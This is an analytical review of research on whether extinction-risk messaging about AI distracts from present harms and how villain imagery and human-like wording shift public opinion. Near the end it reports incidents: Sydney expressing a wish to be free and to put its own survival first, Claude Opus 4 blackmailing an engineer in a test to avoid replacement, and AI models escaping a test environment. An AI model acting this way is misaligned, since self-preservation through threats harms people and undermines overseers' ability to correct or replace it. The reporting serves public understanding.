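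*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 results of a September 2024 search of two scholarly journal databases. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and noted how it defined AI, how it estimated the timing and probability of a disaster, and which economic, material and social conditions it discussed. Almost none of the papers discussed such conditions. They typically describe AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing, as if it needed no chips, investors or data centres. In a rare exception, a paper by Leggett compares runaway AI to the corporate market economy, which in his view already manipulates people and pursues only a return to capital.

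The reviewers also found that academic papers gave AI a villain's mind more often than readers of Bostrom or Omohundro might expect. A "considerable proportion" of the papers connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One expected AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", and such an AI would be more like Radius in *R.U.R.* than a paperclip maximizer. But Bareis and colleagues use "anthropomorphic" broadly. They apply it to researchers who compare machines with people in games and tests, which doesn't require believing that machines have feelings. They also acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases, so their 81 papers may be more one-sided than the whole debate.

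The distraction argument also assumes that attention is limited. Bareis and colleagues argue that any attention the public and politicians give to one imagined future is inevitably taken from another future or from a present problem. This is plausible, but a review of papers has no data on what readers or officials pay attention to, so it can't test the claim.

To check the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms, Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument for it into premises. The first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if these effects are real, extinction talk distracts from present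 harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from anything else.

Most of the proposed effects fail at one of these points. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. Executives were also prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the fourth effect predicts. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they concede some distraction is possible.

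They chose these counterexamples themselves, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the extreme risk. A signed deepfake bill shows that talk of extinction hasn't crowded out every other law, but nobody knows how many such bills there would have been without that talk.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the strategists' case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want laws that reduce the risk, but they argue that the warnings haven't produced a public movement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a widely reported statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide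 of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, as a case of harm by a chatbot.

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. All of them have a professional interest in finding a message that works, but it's less clear that they would favour one theme over another.

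The paper gives three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor theme. First, people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs, so a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but most people then dismiss it. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months will be 512 times as large after three years, but a person who expects the first four months' increase to repeat will predict only a tenfold rise. Warnings about AI that speeds up its own improvement can feel unrealistic because they depend on this kind of growth. Third, people engage with and remember information more when they can connect it to their own lives, which is called the self-reference effect. An AI takeover is harder to relate to than the loss of a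 child, which parents can imagine, because nobody has lived through a takeover.

Films could fill that gap, and Trippenbach and colleagues agree that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control. But they think the heroes and killer robots make AI takeover seem to belong "to the realm of superhero villains". Piper has the same fear, and their evidence is no better than hers. For the claim that the films distort people's understanding, they cite a book by Isaac Asimov and a cultural history of computers. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological effects apply to AI.

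If they do apply, only the self-reference effect gives much reason to expect different results from the two framings. A reader who avoids thinking about death will do so whether the machine hates people or is indifferent to them, and the growth curve is the same in both stories. But most people have seen a hostile machine on screen, and few have a similar memory of an indifferent one. The villain might therefore be easier to picture and harder to take seriously, in which case Yglesias and Piper would each be partly right.

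Nuclear war is a problem for the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, with mobilising the public, although it was full of death. They argue that the audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation fits the asteroid films that Toby Ord mentions less well, since nobody remembers an asteroid destroying a city.

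The message test was a separate online survey of 1,063 people in the United States, run on 20 and 21 October 2025. It covered 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers kept the messages as similar in length as they could. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling for prompting actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

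Researchers call this method *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. A simple version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A score of zero means people chose a message as the best about as often as the worst. The method stops respondents from giving every message top marks, as they tend to do on ordinary rating scales.

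Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and people were more likely to pick those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst in most groups, but 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

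Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences in who answered probably had little effect on the ranking. The choice of wording could matter much more, because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that the theme's average rises to zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better, though they would have had a large gap to close.

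Trippenbach and colleagues analysed their messages by theme and by tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but not by the machine's motive. We therefore can't tell from the low average for existential risk whether messages about a hostile machine would have persuaded more people than messages about an indifferent one.

People also may not act on the threat to jobs, even though jobs came first. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a safer topic for campaigners, since all three messages about them did well.

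Trippenbach and colleagues combine the test with an earlier survey from the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025). It covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about particular harms, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

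The paper also cites various polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but concern about loss of control looks about as common as concern about jobs. If so, the number of people worried about jobs doesn't explain why jobs messages won. They may have won because people know what action on jobs would look like, or because the worry feels closer.

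Seismic also used fifteen questions about AI and society to sort respondents into twenty groups, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry mainly about their own jobs and finances. "World Guardians" tend to be older and wealthier, vote often, sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. They already think AI adds to other large dangers, and 57 percent of them are concerned about AI decisions in warfare. A warning about catastrophe might work better with them than with the average American, so the ranking for the general public may not hold for the people most likely to act.

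### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim on individual readers. In 2024, at the University of Zurich, they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

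Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on measures that included *capability* (how likely AI is to cause or be capable of causing a harm), *likelihood* (how probable the harm is within ten years) and *impact* (how significant the harm would be if it happened). Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact after the first study because they realised that the capability question might mix the two.

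If extinction headlines distract people, the ratings for immediate harms should fall. These are the changes among people who read the existential-risk headlines, in points on the scale:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
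| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Without this correction, a study that tests many outcomes will show a few apparent effects by chance.

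The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, *d* would be roughly 0.25, a small effect but a reasonable one for only five headlines. Six of the seven results for immediate harms were positive. In the first study, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than people who read nothing did.

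The exception is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which the critics would predict but which just missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third study was larger and found a small rise instead. The 95 percent interval calculated from its reported *p*-value is about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings of immediate harms also excludes drops of more than about 0.2. There could still be some distraction, but this evidence suggests it would be tiny.

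In the third study, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. It is odd to think a catastrophe would matter about as much as biased software, so participants may have rated everything high or imagined a fairly mild catastrophe. Either way, the impact question looks like the weakest of the three.

The paper's title says that existential risk narratives don't distract. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants answered questions after seeing a few headlines, while real audiences see warnings for years. Participants could also rate extinction as more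 worrying without rating job losses as less worrying, because the scales didn't require a trade-off. Like the message test, the experiments treated existential risk as a single story, so they can't show whether stories about a hostile machine distract people more than stories about an indifferent one.

Gebru and Bender's complaint is also largely about companies and governments, whose behavior surveys of individuals can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It counts the Zurich results against a simple version of the distraction claim but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' time. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make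 documented harms less visible. It suggests that vivid talk of machine minds might add to this problem, but says the causal role of such talk needs more research.

### Why a weak message need not distract

Trippenbach and colleagues advise against leading with extinction, while Hoes and Gilardi find it harmless. Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three groups of 1,000 people each see a different message and then get the chance to sign a petition for AI regulation.

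| Message | Average worry about jobs (1–10) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 20 |
| Extinction | 7.0 | 40 |
| Jobs | 7.2 | 90 |

The extinction message leaves worry about jobs unchanged, as in Zurich, and does much worse than the jobs message, as in the MaxDiff test. But it still gets twice as many signatures as no message. A MaxDiff test can't show this last result, because it only compares messages with each other and one of them has to come last. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they say that a movement focused on catastrophic risk could be "counterproductive". That would require people who saw the extinction message to sign less often than people who saw no message, and their test had no group that saw no message.

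The petition table also shows a loss that the Zurich experiments couldn't detect. A campaign that can afford only one advert gets 50 fewer signatures per 1,000 viewers if the advert is about extinction rather than jobs, even though no viewer has become less worried about anything. Editors with one front page and committees with one free afternoon face similar choices. If extinction talk does take attention from present harms, it may do so through decisions like these.

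Hoes and Gilardi could have examined the two questions together. They also asked whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact.

The strategists' plan could instead draw attention to nearer harms and away from the catastrophe that Trippenbach and colleagues set out to prevent. The strategists hope that anger over jobs and chatbots will lead to general rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. But they admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots.

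Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. Participants supported six policies, including government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies are close to what someone worried about extinction would ask for. The focus groups were small and had no control group, so they can't show how common it is to support such policies without that worry.

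Engagious advises speakers to begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe a real case of AI models escaping a test environment and hacking others, and only then raise catastrophe. The first round of groups also heard about present harms, but with warnings from AI company leaders instead of the real case. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives were not persuaded.

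## Do menacing images and human-like descriptions change opinion?

Neither the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues nor the Zurich experiments compared a hostile machine with an indifferent one. Other researchers have tested parts of the villain framing separately, by showing people pictures of film robots, describing an AI as having feelings or acting by itself, or rewriting articles so that AI systems "think" and "decide". None of these studies varied the machine's motive, but they show that in most cases such images and descriptions don't change opinion much.

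### Terminators next to a sentence of text

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment inside a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, accompanied by one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, both randomly assigned.

Some participants read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", some read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. One group saw pictures of an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly household robots, and a third saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. A fourth group saw no pictures. Participants then rated their support for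 developing AI, publicly funding it and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

The texts made a small difference. People averaged 2.59 after reading the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after reading the warning (*d* = 0.17). Neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra text, who averaged 2.50. The pictures made no reliable difference on their own.

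The effect of a picture depended on the text beside it (*F*(9, 1908) = 2.55, *p* = .01). *F* compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when there is no effect. This interaction was small, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in answers that the texts and pictures hadn't separately explained. Support for AI was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the warning with Skynet and Ultron.

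That gap of nearly half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, chance alone would put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 points apart. It is fairer to compare only people who read the warning. They averaged 2.41 across all the pictures and 2.22 when the pictures were film villains, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

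Support for AI was lowest in the experiment when a warning appeared beside an image of the Terminator. This is modest evidence against Piper's fear that killer robots make the danger seem ridiculous, since that should have weakened the warning and kept support higher. The evidence is only modest because Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI, not about how believable the danger seemed. Someone might think killer robots are silly and still come away feeling worse about AI.

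Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures had no effect by themselves because people may not have recognised them or known what to conclude from them. Alternatively, people may have been so familiar with such images that seeing another added little. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, so the group shown no pictures may already have had similar images in mind. Every participant also received a definition of AI with the statement that people sometimes describe it as "computers being able to think for themselves", which may have further reduced the difference between the groups.

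An earlier experiment at the same university found even less evidence of an effect. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave 176 students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. Adding warnings to the article didn't change how safe the students thought AI was, how much they worried that it could threaten the human race, or their opinions of it. Only one of some three dozen tests gave a significant result. Students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, but one significant result in that many tests is no more than chance would produce.

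Despite the title, the students' article didn't mention Skynet. The dangers it described were an insurer raising fees for customers who show signs of depression and an employer monitoring bored staff. In another part of the thesis, Obozintsev examined 64 news stories about AI, nine of which mentioned fictional AI. References to *Terminator* typically appeared in stories about autonomous weapons, while HAL appeared in stories about machines that sound or think like people. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the complaint that *Terminator* directs attention to armed robots.

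### An assistant that feels and an assistant that acts alone

Skynet is both sentient, meaning it can sense and feel, and autonomous, meaning it can govern itself. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated these two abilities in four experiments with 2,702 American adults.

Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In Experiment 1, half read that Corion acts completely independently and can turn itself on at any time. In their version, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, stopped its calculations and started reading about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion can't do any of this and stayed off until somebody turned it on. Experiment 2 used the same breeze to vary whether Corion was described as sentient. Some participants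 read that Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time, and others read that it felt nothing.

Everyone then read about Corion's bad day at work, when its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The questions that followed included two measures on seven-point scales. *Perceived harm* was the average of three items about AI in general, such as whether it may harm future generations. *Support for bans* was the average of three items about stopping advanced AI developments, such as "AI-enhanced humans".

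Experiments 3 and 4 combined the descriptions, so that Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 was about twice as large as Experiment 3 and left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels, in case they had clashed with what readers already took them to mean. The paper gives *F* values for these two experiments. With two groups of about equal size, *F* converts to *d* by

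$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of people in the experiment. The last two rows of this table use that formula:

| Experiment | People | Autonomy → perceived harm | Autonomy → support for bans | Sentience → perceived harm | Sentience → support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28* | 0.12 | | |
| 2 | 256 | | | 0.32* | 0.30* |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24* | ±0.06 | ±0.02 | −0.15* |
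| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11* | ±0.01 | ±0.06 | ±0.01 |

An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5 percent level, and ± marks a non-significant result whose direction the *F* value doesn't show.

In the first two experiments, autonomy and sentience appear equally frightening. Sentience seems to have the greater effect on views about policy, because it raised support for bans and autonomy didn't. In Experiments 3 and 4, only autonomy raised perceived harm, and in Experiment 3 describing Corion as sentient slightly reduced support for bans.

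Pauketat and colleagues attribute the change to what readers assume when a description is incomplete. Experiment 2 told readers that Corion had feelings but not whether it could act alone, and many assumed that it could. Describing Corion as sentient raised their rating of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100 (*d* = 1.64). In Experiments 3 and 4, where the text also specified whether Corion could act alone, describing it as sentient raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.4 standard deviations. So Corion's feelings may have frightened people in Experiment 2 mainly because they implied that it was autonomous. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports this account. But the researchers also note that ChatGPT had been released by the time of Experiment 3, which could have changed how people react to descriptions of machine feelings.

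This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does. The averages in the paper's meta-analysis, *d* = 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, don't measure threat alone. They pool 42 effects on seven outcomes, most of them unrelated to threat, such as how much of a mind readers thought Corion had and how well they thought people should treat AI. Sentience has the higher average because it has large effects on perceived mind.

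The conclusion about threat is less secure than four experiments might suggest. The effect of autonomy on perceived harm shrank from 0.28 to 0.24 to 0.11 as the samples grew, and it only just reached significance in the largest experiment (*p* = .043). The average of the three results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.16. Finding a significant effect for autonomy and a non-significant one for sentience also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. In Experiment 4, the effect on perceived harm was 0.11 for autonomy and 0.06 for sentience, though the sentience effect could be in either direction. If sentience also increased fear, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

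The effects are also small for such strong descriptions. In Experiment 1, the text raised the rating of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The questions may partly explain this, because they asked about AI in general and not about Corion. Perhaps people found Corion alarming but didn't generalise from one office assistant.

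Making AI seem more autonomous never raised support for bans, even though people who thought AI was more harmful did tend to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. The result in Experiment 4 is precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Beliefs changed with little change in policy support, which may be partly due to the particular bans, since a ban on AI-enhanced humans isn't an obvious response to an assistant that turns itself on.

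A villain like Skynet has both abilities, and Pauketat and colleagues predicted that this combination would be the most threatening. They found only partial support for this in Experiment 3 and none in Experiment 4. In both experiments, a sentient Corion also made readers more protective of AI systems, for example by leading them to agree more strongly that such systems deserve respect. A storyteller who makes a machine capable of hating people may therefore also give the audience a reason to sympathise with it, as viewers of *R.U.R.* might with Radius.

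### Rewriting the verbs

The villain version of the invoice story relied on verbs such as "defied" and "sabotaged", but most human-like language about AI is milder. Journalists write that a model learns, thinks or answers, and critics say these words mislead readers about what the systems are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim.

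Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans without a computing background answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Each set of excerpts came in two versions. To make one less human-like, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences in which the AI acted by itself so that people used it as a tool. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

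Thirteen outcomes covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. With the two topics combined, the data for twelve of them were about 4 to 9 times more likely if human-like language had no effect than if it had one (7.1 times for loss of control). The result was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do.

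These Bayes factors compare no effect with the effects that Hou and colleagues considered small but meaningful, around an eighth of the width of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. That is a large effect to expect from a change of verbs. They also repeated the analysis for each topic separately with predicted effects half as large. The number of results that favoured no effect by at least 3 to 1, their threshold for moderate evidence, fell from 17 of 26 to 5. The researchers describe their results as generally consistent across these settings, and no result became moderate evidence for an effect. But the evidence against effects of a quarter of a point is much weaker than the evidence against effects of half a point.

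A fifth group of 97 people read a packet about catastrophe. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included this packet to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, and found that it could. The table shows the average change in each group on five-point scales, where higher scores mean more worry about losing control, more faith in safety testing, and a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

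| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Catastrophe | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The catastrophe readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively afterwards, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also trusted safety testing less, where the data fit a change 37 times better. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, which is central to both the villain and the indifference framing, because the data fit no change only about 1.5 times better than a change.

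That last test compares the catastrophe readers only with their own earlier answers, and this is a poor comparison because the questions had changed. Before reading, people said whether AI can influence opinions and whether humans may rely on it too much, both easy to agree with. Afterwards, they said whether humans might become unable to switch AI off. This change probably explains why agreement fell in all five groups.

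The other groups answered the same questions, so they can serve as a rough control. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among catastrophe readers and by an average of 0.35 among people who read neutral articles about language models. On this comparison, the catastrophe packet left people about 0.2 points more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the reported *p*-values, is roughly 0.03 to 0.39. This is weak evidence, partly because the groups may not be quite alike. The researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, and exclusions removed 3 of the 100 catastrophe readers but 38 of the 200 people who read the neutral articles.

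Even if the packet made people worry more about losing control, the experiment can't show which picture of AI was responsible, because the packet mixed several. A blackmailing machine sounds like a villain. The overview of risks describes AI systems whose goals drift and that seek power, which is closer to the indifference framing, and one of Hinton's fears was false information on the internet. The experiment therefore doesn't show that villain imagery changes opinion while human-like wording has no effect.

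Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and had the language model GPT-5.4 count the human-like phrases. They report "strong evidence" that the catastrophe packet made people's own wording more human-like, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. On the scale in their appendix, strong evidence starts at 10, and anything between one third and 3 is inconclusive or weak. In the next paragraph of the paper, they call a slightly larger factor of 2.893 weak. People also described a different conversation after reading than before, which could by itself have changed their wording.

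### What a test of motive would need

The villain and indifference framings differ in *w*, the weight on human welfare in the toy formula. Neither description of Corion gives any information about *w*, so the autonomous Corion isn't necessarily the indifferent machine, nor the sentient Corion the villain. Autonomy fits both framings, since Skynet is as autonomous as a paperclip maximiser. Feelings don't imply hostility either, since a machine that enjoys a breeze may also be fond of people. The autonomous Corion also doesn't behave much like the optimiser in the indifference framing. Omohundro's chess robot would protect its goal from any change, while Corion abandons its maths because the weather has become more interesting.

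Corion also never harms anyone, and if anyone in the story behaves badly, it is the boss. The human-like verbs in the articles don't test motive either, because a devoted helper also thinks and decides. The film pictures are hostile, but Bingaman and colleagues compared them with speakers, friendly robots and blank space, and their warning about the end of humanity gave no reason why it would happen.

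A direct test would keep the event and the harm the same and change only the reason. An AI system cuts the power to a hospital, for instance, either because it despises the people inside or because a factory it runs can use the electricity. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the sample size is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For *d* = 0.15,

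$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.0225} \approx 700$$

So a study with two groups needs about 1,400 people, and one with a third group that reads nothing about AI needs about 2,100.

There are reasons to plan for an effect of this size or smaller. The hopeful and alarming sentences in the 2020 survey differed by 0.17, and autonomy raised perceived harm by an average of about 0.16. Both comparisons were starker than one between two machines that do equal harm for different reasons. If the true difference is 0.10, each group needs almost 1,600 people. The same formula, turned round, shows what the existing studies could reliably detect:

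| Comparison | People per group | Smallest *d* with 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| Obozintsev: warnings or none | about 88 | 0.42 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 1: autonomy or none | about 127 | 0.35 |
| Hou and colleagues: human-like or plain, topics combined | about 359 | 0.21 |
| Bingaman and colleagues: warning or hopeful sentence | about 497 | 0.18 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Experiment 4: autonomy or none | about 725 | 0.15 |

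Only the last of these is large enough to find an effect of 0.15 reliably, which is why its finding that autonomy doesn't raise support for bans deserves more weight than the same finding in Experiment 1. (The figure for Hou and colleagues is a rough one, because they also used people's earlier answers.)

If some readers see hatred in the indifferent version, as Barrett and Keil's experiment suggests they might, the study would need more participants. Suppose 90 percent of people who read the hostile version think the machine is hostile, but so do 30 percent of people who read the indifferent version. The two groups then differ by only 60 percentage points in their belief about the motive. If believing in hostility changes worry by 0.15 standard deviations, the groups will differ in worry by just 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting that difference would take more than 1,900 people per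 group.

Asking people about AI some days beforehand would further reduce the sample needed, because the researchers could adjust for people's existing opinions. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.15 falls by roughly half, from 700 to about 360 per group. The questions would have to be the same both times, or the researchers would run into the problem that Hou and colleagues had with loss of control.

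## Did language-model incidents make the villain framing more persuasive?

The experiments on images and wording used film stills, rewritten articles and an imaginary office assistant. Since 2023 people have also been able to react to real cases in which language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, threatened people, deceived them or broke rules, often in fluent first-person English. Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, so people who use the indifference framing have had to rely on thought experiments. A chatbot that writes about wanting to be free sounds like a film character, which may have made the villain framing more believable than thought experiments about abstract optimisers.

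A language-model incident could make someone more concerned about AI in general, make them think people are more likely to lose control of AI, or make them think AI wants to hurt people. Only the last of these would make the villain framing more persuasive relative to the indifference framing.

A made-up example shows how easily the three run together. Someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is hostile, a 10 percent chance that it is indifferent and an 80 percent chance that it is harmless. Then they read that an AI system threatened an engineer. They think a hostile or an indifferent system would do this half the time, and a harmless one only 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the chance of the incident and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent:

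| AI is | Before | Chance of the incident | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| Indifferent | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| Harmless | 80% | 5% | 29% |

Belief in a hostile AI has more than tripled, but so has belief in an indifferent one, so the reader has learned nothing about which of the two is right. Suppose instead that the reader assumes only a hostile machine would threaten anyone, and gives the indifferent machine the same 5 percent chance of making threats as the harmless one. Belief in hostility then rises to 53 percent and belief in indifference falls to 5 percent. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people know that a machine with no ill will can have reasons to lie and threaten. Omohundro argued that it can, but films rarely show this.

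### Three incidents before 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft let some users try a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had invited some of these replies by asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the dark side of a personality. The newspaper ran the transcript under a headline quoting the chatbot's wish to be alive. Sydney also told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It could search the web and write text, and it did not carry out its threats. Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

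In May 2025, Anthropic first reported the blackmail tests that Hou and colleagues later included in their catastrophe packet. The company placed its model Claude Opus 4 in an invented firm, where it read emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. In June, the company reported similar behaviour in models from several other developers. The BBC's May headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", was accurate but didn't mention that the firm, the engineer and the affair were fictional. The model behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot. The engineer was an obstacle to the model staying in operation, and nothing in the scenario required it to dislike the engineer.

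In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in a 1992 video game. The posts made Grok sound like a villain, but xAI apologised and blamed new instructions that had encouraged the chatbot not to worry about offending people. The indifference framing doesn't explain the posts well either, since they served no obvious goal. Probably the best explanation, and the one critics such as Gebru would give, is that people at the company changed some instructions and didn't check the results carefully enough.

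In these cases, the villainous talk came from Sydney and Grok, which did little else, while the strategic behaviour came from Claude in a fictional office scenario.

### The attack on Hugging Face

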